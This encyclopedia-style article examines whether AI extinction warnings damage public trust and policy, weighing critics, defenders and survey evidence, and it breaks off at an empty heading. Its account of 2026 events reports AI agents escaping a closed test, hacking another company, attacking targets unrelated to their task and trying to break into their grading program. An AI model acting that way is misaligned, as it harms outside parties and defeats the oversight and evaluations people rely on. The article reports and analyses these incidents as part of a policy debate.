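# Existential-risk warnings about AI and their effects on public trust and policy

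## What trust in technology means and how extinction warnings entered the AI debate

Existential-risk warnings about AI are public statements that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. A few researchers had made such statements for decades. The warnings reached the wider public in 2023, months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, when well-known scientists and the heads of leading AI companies signed open statements about the danger. Critics, including the journal *Nature*, replied that talk of doomsday draws attention away from the harm AI does now. Some add that it erodes trust in technology and pushes governments towards bad rules. Defenders consider the warnings honest and necessary, and a third group wants scientists and officials to discuss both today's harms and the risk of extinction.

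### The things people trust

Trust in technology is the general expectation that new technology will do more good than harm and that people can rely on it. Someone can hold that expectation and still doubt a particular AI system, or use the system daily and think poorly of the company that sells it. Trust in AI companies is the expectation that developers and their leaders will act in the public's interest. Trust in science is the expectation that researchers know their subject and report it honestly. Trust in government on AI is the expectation that officials can write sensible rules and enforce them. Philosophers draw similar distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they write mostly about trust between people, but some write separately about trust in institutions, government and science.

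Survey firms get quite different numbers depending on what kind of trust they ask about. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), from the public relations firm's yearly international survey, put trust in the technology sector at 76%, in AI companies at 56% and in AI itself at 49%. For the sector figure, people rated on a nine-point scale how far they trusted businesses in the industry "to do what is right", and Edelman counted the top four points as trust, as its *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025) explains. The 76% therefore measures trust in technology businesses, not in technology itself.

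Trust in AI in general can also fall while trust in a particular AI product holds or grows. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling firm Morning Consult, found that the share of US adults who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. In the year to April 2026, however, net trust in Google's AI system Gemini (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it) rose six points.

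The distinction matters for policy. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in government tended to favour regulating AI, while people with more trust in AI companies or technologies were less inclined to support restrictions. A warning that reduced trust in AI companies might therefore be accompanied by more support for regulation, and one that reduced trust in government by less. This is an inference from correlations, and the survey does not establish which attitude causes which.

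These kinds of trust are connected. People judge a technology partly by their confidence in the institutions that develop, market and regulate it, according to IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*. The article uses genetically modified food as a comparison. About 88% of scientists in one survey considered such food safe, but the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. Most shoppers can't evaluate a toxicology trial, so they rely on their opinion of the people in charge.

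### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is whether a person, institution or system deserves trust, whatever people believe about it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has built much of her work on trust around this distinction. Her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* called the aim of having more trust "a stupid aim". People who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, trusted too much. She recommends "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", which requires judging whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. One may trust a schoolteacher to teach reading but not to drive the school minibus.

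On this view, a fall in polled trust in AI companies is a loss only if the companies deserve that trust. If they are untrustworthy, people who trust them less have corrected a mistake. Anyone who says that extinction warnings "damage trust" therefore needs to say who is losing trust and how trustworthy they are.

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill (2002) is also wary of polls. She argues that people who answer pollsters average out the careful distinctions they make in life, and that when they have a real choice, their conduct is better evidence than their words. AI is an example, since Laughlin reported that self-reported chatbot use in the United States rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and kept rising after trust in AI brands had begun to slip. But O'Neill grants that conduct is poor evidence when people cannot opt out, which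 may be the case for employees whose firms have adopted AI.

In her lectures, she also regards deception as the real enemy of trust and separates it from honest error. A passer-by who gives wrong directions in good faith, for example, has not deceived anyone. By the same reasoning, a scientist who sincerely predicts a disaster that never arrives would lose credit for competence but not for honesty, while a company that exaggerated a danger to make its product look powerful would lose credit for both.

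### Existential risk, near-term harms and framing

In the AI debate, existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Near-term harms are those that AI causes now or may cause soon, such as bias in automated decisions, fraud, job loss and harm to children. Many possible harms fall between these categories. For example, humanity would recover from a cyberattack that shut down hospitals across a continent, but people often discuss such catastrophes alongside extinction.

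Ordinary people seem to distinguish AI's existential risks from its immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used factor analysis, which groups survey answers that rise and fall together, and found that ratings of the two kinds of risk formed separate groups. They also note that the two are not mutually exclusive, although public debate often treats them as if they were.

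Framing means emphasising some considerations about a subject so that they weigh more in people's judgement. Different frames can both be accurate. For example, a journalist can describe an AI system that finds security flaws as helping hospitals or as helping thieves. Existential-risk framing presents AI mainly as a possible cause of extinction or permanent loss of control. Broad framing presents near-term harms and existential risk as parts of one problem.

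### How a survey experiment works

If concern about AI rises in the months after a famous warning, a poll alone cannot show whether the warning caused the rise, because much else happened in those months. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning participants to groups, showing each group a different message and then asking everyone the same questions. The groups should be alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be luck must come from the message. Hoes and Gilardi, for instance, recruited 10,800 people for three such experiments in 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks, others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers also preregistered 69 hypotheses, which means they put them on file before collecting data and could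 not choose them afterwards to suit the results. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of the 69 would look like real effects even if no headline had any effect, so they also report results corrected for the number of tests.

Researchers usually report the result as a coefficient. If participants rate their concern from 1 to 7 and the coefficient for a message is 0.3, those who read the message averaged 0.3 points higher than the control group. That is 5% of the scale's six-point range, about the shift one would see if three in ten readers moved up one point. A negative coefficient means the message lowered concern. Researchers normally add a 95% confidence interval, a range of effect sizes that fit the data. If the range includes zero, they cannot rule out that the message had no effect. Coefficients from different scales need converting before comparison. For example, 0.28 on a scale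 of 1 to 5 is 7% of the range, which corresponds to 0.42 on a scale of 1 to 7. Even a well-run experiment of this type measures only the effect of a few minutes' reading, while public opinion forms over years of coverage.

### The public warnings, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Its signatories, who included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but no leading laboratory did. They wrote about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so the letter's framing was broader than its reputation suggests.

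The second text was much narrower. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, released a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bengio signed again, along with fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The sentence presents AI purely as an existential risk, naming no near-term harm and proposing no policy. Much of the later criticism was directed at this statement.

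In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best human minds. Both are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation whose researchers had worried about the dangers of such AI since long before ChatGPT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers train AI systems without designing their goals directly, so a superintelligence made with present methods would pursue aims of its own and kill everyone in the process. They call for an international halt to its development.

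Other people who worried about AI disliked this tone. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "doomerism", often expressed in language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, had peaked in 2023 and 2024. He still thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Events that summer provided concrete examples of the dangers behind the warnings. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a closed test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that OpenAI had been testing two models, one of them unreleased, and that Anthropic and Meta admitted within weeks that their own AI tools had carried out hacks. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face noticed the attack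 at first. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them, though nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every leading developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

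In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Two senior colleagues publicly backed the substance of the charge. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their builders intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, but added that present models pose little risk. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, and that work continues because of commercial incentives and fear of less careful rivals. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026)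 collected the posts.

Amodei's own essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and he had seen from the Hugging Face attack what a badly aligned swarm of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might seize the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His claim differed from Hubinger's because it described a catastrophe short of extinction. He proposed a series of measures rather than a halt: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company, then joint limits among companies in democracies, then coordination between governments worldwide. He also thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models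 were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman and Musk endorsed the new call.

This time the message reached a wide audience. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news of companies asking for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei published a sequel on 30 November and revealed that Anthropic had delayed a training run.

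### Where the positions differ

People dispute whether the speakers mean what they say. Coxon insisted that the fear inside the companies was not a marketing stunt. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, was shocked by the posts but told the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" while Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. O'Neill's talk offers a partial test, since she considers making oneself vulnerable to one's audience good evidence of trustworthiness. Coxon gave up a job to speak. A chief executive gives up less by writing an essay, but does give up something by delaying a training run, though none of these acts makes a forecast of extinction more accurate.

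The other disagreements are about the effects of extinction warnings. Critics and defenders disagree over whether the warnings lower trust at all and, if they do, whether people lose trust in technology or only in the companies that build AI. They also disagree over the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces attention to near-term harms. On legislation, critics think fear led lawmakers to pass rules they did not understand, while defenders think the rules were overdue precautions. Those who favour a broad framing still have to establish whether people who hear about fraud and extinction in the same message take both seriously or dismiss both.

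## The case that extinction warnings damage trust and policy

Two groups of critics argue that extinction warnings do harm, but they want opposite things from government. Alex Hanna, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who study how AI affects society, want strict rules for the products companies already sell, and think the warnings help companies avoid such rules. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, and the investor Marc Andreessen want few rules, and think the warnings are leading to too many. David Sacks, another investor, later brought similar views to the White House. The two arguments are easy to confuse because Thierer and his co-authors quote Bender to support theirs.

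### Critics who want stricter rules for today's AI

On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major responded to the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause with a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). The pause letter had cited their paper on large language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people identify synthetic media. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, and that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, the taking of artists' and writers' data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few companies. The charge that it ignored current harms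 is a little unfair, since the letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs.

The four fear that the warnings make people trust AI too much, whereas the usual concern is that they make people trust it too little. Someone who hears chatbots described as "powerful digital minds" may imagine a thinking being behind the text and believe whatever it produces. The same person may blame the machine when something goes wrong, which lets the company that built it escape responsibility. So the four want companies to disclose their training data and model designs and to be accountable for what their products generate. They also want gig workers, migrants and others affected by AI to have a say, and don't trust technology executives or academics who depend on industry money to decide for them.

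Hanna and Bender list more of the present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*: wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. They think regulators get misdirected because companies publish research reports that attribute intelligence to their products but withhold the data outsiders would need to check the claims. In their account, people who fear extinction then cite the reports, and officials respond to imaginary scenarios. Their examples include a 155-page paper in which Microsoft researchers claimed to find "intelligence" in the output of GPT-4, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

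Part of this argument has aged badly. Hanna and Bender wrote that language models cannot reason and that rogue machines are a fantasy. In January 2026, Bender still held that stories of AI ending humanity were far from reality, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Six months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. But the complaint about priorities does not depend on what the most advanced systems can do, because a landlord's faulty screening software harms tenants regardless.

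The argument gained scientific standing in June 2023, when an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". A month earlier, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, described the warnings as science fiction dressed up as science. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes the editorial and replies that a possible disaster of this size deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

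*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editors' two main complaints. The first is that stories of an all-powerful machine encourage nations to race to build one, which brings companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and raises the danger of war with AI weapons. The second is that a small circle of executives and technologists comes to dominate the debate, at the expense of everyone else with something to say about AI.

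### Critics who want fewer rules

In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (2024), Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They accept that algorithms can pose real threats and that many people raise them calmly. They object to language meant to terrify the public and lawmakers into halting progress, and argue that such rhetoric does harm.

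Critics of extinction warnings think the damage happens in stages. Frightening stories attract readers, heavy coverage pushes politicians to act, and politicians act against whichever harm looks largest. An editor at the *Guardian* said that a piece on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, John Kennedy of Louisiana suggested that deliberations begin from the assumption that AI wants to kill us. The next month, the British government chose Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce. He had recently proposed confining work on "God-like AI" to a secure facility and making it illegal everywhere else.

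Weiss-Blatt and colleagues fear that such rules would stop useful inventions, especially open-source AI, and would require governments to monitor computing worldwide. They compare the rules with American policies adopted out of fear, such as the internment of Japanese people in the Second World War and domestic spying after the attacks of September 2001. They also cite Bertrand Russell's 1951 prediction that human life would end within the century unless a single government held all the major weapons. The world survived without one, but governments that feared nuclear weapons also signed treaties to limit them, so the example is less one-sided than Weiss-Blatt and colleagues suggest.

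Thierer objects more broadly to the precautionary principle, the view that governments should restrict a possibly dangerous activity before anyone has proved the danger. He argued to the House Judiciary Committee that Europe's "regulate-first" approach, unlike America's "try-first" one, treats entrepreneurs as guilty of some theoretical future crime until they prove their innocence. He said small firms suffer most because they struggle with complicated and costly compliance. In 2024 he had warned another House panel against a "regulatory cage", in testimony published by the R Street Institute, where he works. When Texas and Virginia turned away from European-style rules in 2025, Thierer republished his article about it under the title "More States Reject Fear-Based AI Regulation".

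These critics argue that the people harmed by a bad rule often go unnoticed, because they would have benefited from a product that never arrived. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, an AI scientist and educator, argues that oil companies spread fear of nuclear energy for years, that few plants were built as a result, and that millions died early from the air pollution of other fuels. An opinion piece in The Fulcrum, *Fear of AI Makes for Bad Policy*, makes the same comparison. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* (2026) gives the example of driverless taxis, which some research found to be up to 96% less likely than human drivers to be in crashes that injure people. It reports that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, retreated from supporting them, and that a drivers' group backed by Uber applauded. These examples show that alarm can block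 a useful technology, but none involves a fear of human extinction, so they don't show that extinction warnings have had this effect.

Andreessen made the most combative version of this case in June 2023, in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z. He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). He defines a moral panic as a contagion that inflates a concern, perhaps a legitimate one, until people can no longer deal sensibly with serious problems. He also calls the extinction forecast unscientific because its believers cannot say what observation would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near. It is fair to ask this of a vague forecast, but his own view, that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a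 toaster, is harder to defend after the Hugging Face attack.

Andreessen would not accept Gebru as an ally, because he treats worries about hate speech, misinformation, lost jobs and inequality as further panics. He also lists "AI ethicist" among the jobs in which people are paid to be doomers. The one risk of misuse he accepts is that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, which he would counter with existing criminal law and AI built for defence. He thinks the greatest danger is that China wins the AI race.

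### The claim that warnings serve AI companies

Critics in both groups suspect that AI companies profit from the fear, but they disagree about how. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem*, Bender calls the rhetoric "a large distraction and a sales technique" because it implies that a company that might build a world-ending monster must have built something very special. In *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna argue that the products are less remarkable than they look and call the technology behind chatbots a parlour trick. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work. The institute argues that companies that say AGI is months or weeks away have made its effects on society central to their pitch to investors.

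The warnings may also give companies influence over policy. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues quote the AI ethicist Rumman Chowdhury, who thinks the companies present their technology as so terrible that only its builders are skilled enough to contain it. Officials who believe this will ask those builders for advice. Mitchell, in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, said the pause letter put forward priorities that benefit the Future of Life Institute's supporters. PC Gamer noted that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation.

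Andreessen suspects companies of wanting regulation. He compares the AI debate to American Prohibition, when sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers profited from the ban. His "Baptists" are the people who preach the panic, and his "Bootleggers" are those who take advantage of it (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Large firms can afford to comply with a licensing law that would ruin a start-up. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the financial crisis, to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and Andreessen says the same banks are now much larger. Ng likewise accuses big AI companies of exaggerating danger to block open-source rivals.

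*Nature*'s editors thought doomsday talk weakened the case for regulation, whereas Andreessen thinks companies use it to get regulation. Both could be right only if companies got rules written to suit them, such as licences for future models and no rules for the products they sell today. A company's motive for giving a warning also doesn't determine whether the warning is true. Andreessen has an interest too, since his firm invests in AI, and many signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction were academics with no product to sell.

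### The critics' argument, step by step

In both cases, critics argue that the prominence of the warnings leads to bad rules, but they differ on how.

| Step | Critics who want stricter rules | Critics who want fewer rules |
|---|---|---|
| The warnings are prominent | Extinction gets attention that documented harms deserve | Extinction gets attention that calm debate deserves |
| They change what people believe | People think AI is more powerful than it is | People think AI is more dangerous than it is |
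| Trust or attention shifts | People trust AI's output and its makers too much, and overlook present harms | People trust useful technology too little |
| Rules get worse | Present products escape regulation | Rules for speculative dangers suffocate innovation |

If the warnings are as prominent as the critics believe, they should take up a large share of AI news and legislative hearings compared with fraud, bias or jobs. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues chose their examples for being extreme, including a *Time* cover from June 2023 about "the end of humanity", so the examples cannot show how common such coverage is. They also cite interviews with early signatories of the pause letter, most of whom did not expect an apocalypse and many of whom cared more about present problems. Editors may therefore have done more than scientists to make extinction the headline, in which case it would make little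 difference if scientists said less about it.

If the claim about beliefs is right, people who read a warning should think AI is more dangerous, or more capable, than similar people who did not read it, and the difference should last. Polls should also show opinion shifting after the open letters by more than the arrival of ChatGPT can explain. One reason for doubt comes from Andreessen himself, who traces the fear of rebellious inventions back through the *Terminator* films and *Frankenstein* to the myth of Prometheus. If the fear is that old and that common, one more statement may add little to it. Ng, writing before the summer of 2026, thought the extinction message had "largely failed" with the public and worried more about messages on warfare, the environment, jobs and children. If he was right, critics who blame extinction warnings for bad laws would have to show that the warnings influenced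 officials directly rather than by frightening voters.

The critics predict opposite effects on trust. Gebru and her co-authors' argument implies that people who read extinction warnings will become more willing to believe a chatbot's answers, while Thierer and Andreessen's implies that they will lose trust in technology generally and avoid products that could help them. If readers lost trust only in AI companies, that would confirm neither prediction.

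The advertising theory also has a problem here, because a company that frightens the public to impress customers risks losing those customers. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues hold that panic is marketing, but also that it turns people against AI. Both claims can be true if different audiences react differently. They quote Brian Merchant, then a columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, who argued that scaring off customers doesn't matter to a company that is selling fearsome power. Investors and corporate buyers may want that power while voters dread it. But voters elect the people who write the rules, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that playing up future catastrophe would be risky for a company because it would probably bring more regulation now. So the theory works best for a firm that needs investment urgently and thinks lawmakers are slow, or one that expects to write the rules itself.

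The distraction hypothesis is the claim about attention, and Swoboda and colleagues set it out more carefully than its supporters do, as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that these four effects distract people from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

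Investment shows why the separate questions are useful. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, in the same period as the warnings. The paper argues that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry, and that some of the money could pay for work on present harms. Its answer to the point about executives is similar. Business leaders dominate policy debates in many industries, and in tobacco and energy they usually played risks down. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

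Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Some of their evidence is also weak. Newsom's veto was one governor's decision, and California's legislators had already spent time on the bill. Although a whole society's attention is not a fixed quantity, a single meeting can cover only a limited number of topics. Swoboda and colleagues accept that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, and defend the choice by noting that climate summits put global warming before habitat loss. They also concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent a loss of control.

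This leaves two versions of the hypothesis. In the modest one, extinction displaces other subjects at particular meetings or in particular budgets. In the sweeping one, the public and lawmakers care less about present harms than they otherwise would. For the sweeping version to be true, people who read about extinction would have to rate bias and fraud as less urgent than people who did not, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether they do. Newspapers and legislatures would also have to neglect those subjects as they discuss extinction more.

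To show that the warnings led to worse rules, critics would need to point to laws that came after the warnings, whose drafters cited extinction and whose provisions match the danger described. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues rely partly on counts of AI bills in general, citing more than 90 by midsummer 2023 and nearly 600 in the states alone by April 2024. Several of the measures they criticise came from ordinary worries. Italy blocked ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley's proposals dealt with privacy and children as well as foreign adversaries. The State Department paid for a report that compared advanced AI to weapons of mass destruction, but it commissioned the report in November 2022, months before the open letters.

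It would count against Hanna and Bender's case if a legislature passed many laws on deepfakes, discrimination and fraud, and against Thierer's if it passed almost no restrictions on advanced AI. Even a law that resulted from the warnings would not prove that they did harm, because whether a strict rule is bad depends partly on how real the danger is. Fear of fire, for example, led cities to adopt sensible building codes. Critics who cite a strict rule as evidence that the warnings were a mistake therefore cannot just assume that the danger is imaginary. Thierer could answer that frightened lawmakers neglect trade-offs even when the danger is real. That claim is easier to check, because one can see whether lawmakers consulted people who understood the technology, estimated the costs and defined what they were regulating.

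## The case for open warnings and the case for a broader framing

Some defenders of extinction warnings accept that they may reduce public trust in technology, but think that people who see a severe danger should describe it plainly anyway. Others who take the danger seriously would present it alongside fraud, bias and job loss, because they think there is no need to choose between present and future risks. Price holds both views, which are compatible.

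### Big bang, low bar

Price wanted a slogan about risk as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and suggested "big bang, low bar". It means that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thought *Nature*'s editors had overlooked this when they told people to stop talking about doomsday.

The argument starts from the fact that some mistakes are worse than others, with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because sending a real one home is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both places, whoever risks the worse mistake has to meet the higher standard of proof. If AI might kill everyone, ignoring a real danger would be far worse than investigating an imaginary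 one. People who want to dismiss the danger therefore carry the heavier burden of proof, and Price asks whether they have honestly estimated the chance that they are wrong.

A danger's expected loss is the number of people it could kill multiplied by its probability. If officials look into any danger with an expected loss of at least one death, the minimum probability that warrants their attention falls as the potential death toll rises. It is 1 in 100 for a danger that could kill 100 people and 1 in eight billion for one that could kill eight billion.

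Hospitals and airlines have checklists for familiar dangers, but nobody can learn by trial and error about a disaster that happens only once. For new dangers, Price advises people to listen to experts and expect unwelcome news from them. He is also suspicious when people with something to lose attack the experts' motives. He acknowledges that experts disagree about AI, and he takes no side on how likely extinction is. His argument requires only that enough serious scientists are worried to make a confident dismissal unreasonable.

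### The Challenger launch, airliners and AI

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the rocket company Thiokol, had warned managers in a memo that the O-ring seals in the booster rockets could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials were appalled, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers, and all seven crew members died.

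NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 launches, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

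Price wants a much stricter standard for AI than NASA's, since the shuttle carried seven people and the world holds eight billion. He bases it on commercial aviation, assuming about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year. That is one accident in roughly 12 million flights, which he rounds to one in 10 million. He treats this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could wipe out humanity.

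The limit is a judgement, and multiplying probability by deaths would give a far stricter one. At NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000, a shuttle launch carried an expected loss of 0.00007 deaths, while a 1 in 10 million chance of killing eight billion people carries an expected loss of 800. To match the shuttle, the chance of extinction would have to be about 1 in 114 trillion, which no engineer could demonstrate for any technology. It is also unclear whether the AI limit should apply to each new model, each year or AI development as a whole, whereas the aviation figure applies to each flight. But these details matter little if the worried experts are even roughly right, because Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is at least a million times the limit.

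One objection is that the shuttle engineers had objective probabilities and nobody has them for AI. Price replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, and people who manage risks routinely have to rely on rough, contested expert estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. But the difference is larger than this suggests, because rockets had a record of failures to count and AI forecasters have no record of past extinctions. Feynman describes a safety officer who had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100.

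AI has had partial failures, and NASA misread failures of this kind before the Challenger disaster. Hot gas had eroded the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, in one case by a third of the seal's radius. A test seal had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman answered that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the engineers did not understand the system. The same reasoning applies to the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI's agents were not supposed to leave their test. This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not give a probability of extinction.

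The other objection is known as Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a mugger promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal a reward so vast that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over his wallet. If tiny probabilities count, anyone could stop any project by inventing a large enough disaster. Price calls this a reasonable point and says the practical answer is to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. His evidence is a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website whose readers take existential risk unusually seriously.

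The argument depends more on the experts than the slogan "Big bang, low bar" suggests. By that slogan alone, we would have to take the mugger seriously as well as the engineer. Unlike the mugger, the engineer knows something about the machine, so the argument again depends on how much anyone knows about superintelligence.

### Silence and misplaced trust

Another argument for speaking plainly is that trust maintained by silence is misplaced, in O'Neill's sense. Feynman thought NASA's figures had encouraged ordinary citizens to fly in the shuttle as if it had the safety of an airliner. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, died on Challenger. Feynman could not tell whether managers had exaggerated to protect their funding or had sincerely believed their numbers because they talked too little with their engineers. In either case, he wrote, NASA owed citizens the truth about the shuttle, even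 if the government then withdrew its support.

Misplaced trust may also fall further after an accident. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, tested a similar idea on 328 British adults. Half read an official's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine was 60% effective. The other half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise figure. Both groups trusted the official equally. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%. Trust fell in both groups, but it ended up about a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) lower among those who had read the confident statement. Admitting uncertainty limited the loss of trust even though the cautious statement was also wrong, since 40% lies outside its range.

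The vaccine announcement was hypothetical and participants learned of the error within minutes, so the experiment is only suggestive evidence about AI. If the result applies to AI, it counts against overconfident warnings as well as overconfident reassurance. If someone builds superintelligence and humanity survives, scientists who gave a range of probabilities should keep more of their credibility than Yudkowsky and Soares, who predicted that everyone would die.

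Candour also has disadvantages. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* describes preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks increased trust but made people less willing to accept the vaccine. An honest warning about AI might likewise raise trust in the speaker but put people off the technology, and defenders of open warnings have to be willing to accept that risk.

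Expressing uncertainty vaguely seems to damage trust more than expressing it in numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* reports two studies in which admitting uncertainty without any figures reduced people's trust in the information more than a numerical range did. It lowered trust in the source in only one of the studies. This is a problem for AI scientists, whose estimates differ so widely that an honest range might run from almost nothing to almost certain. As a possible remedy, *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a follow-up message, perhaps from someone other than the original speaker, explaining that tentative results are a normal part of research.

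### From attention to public alarm

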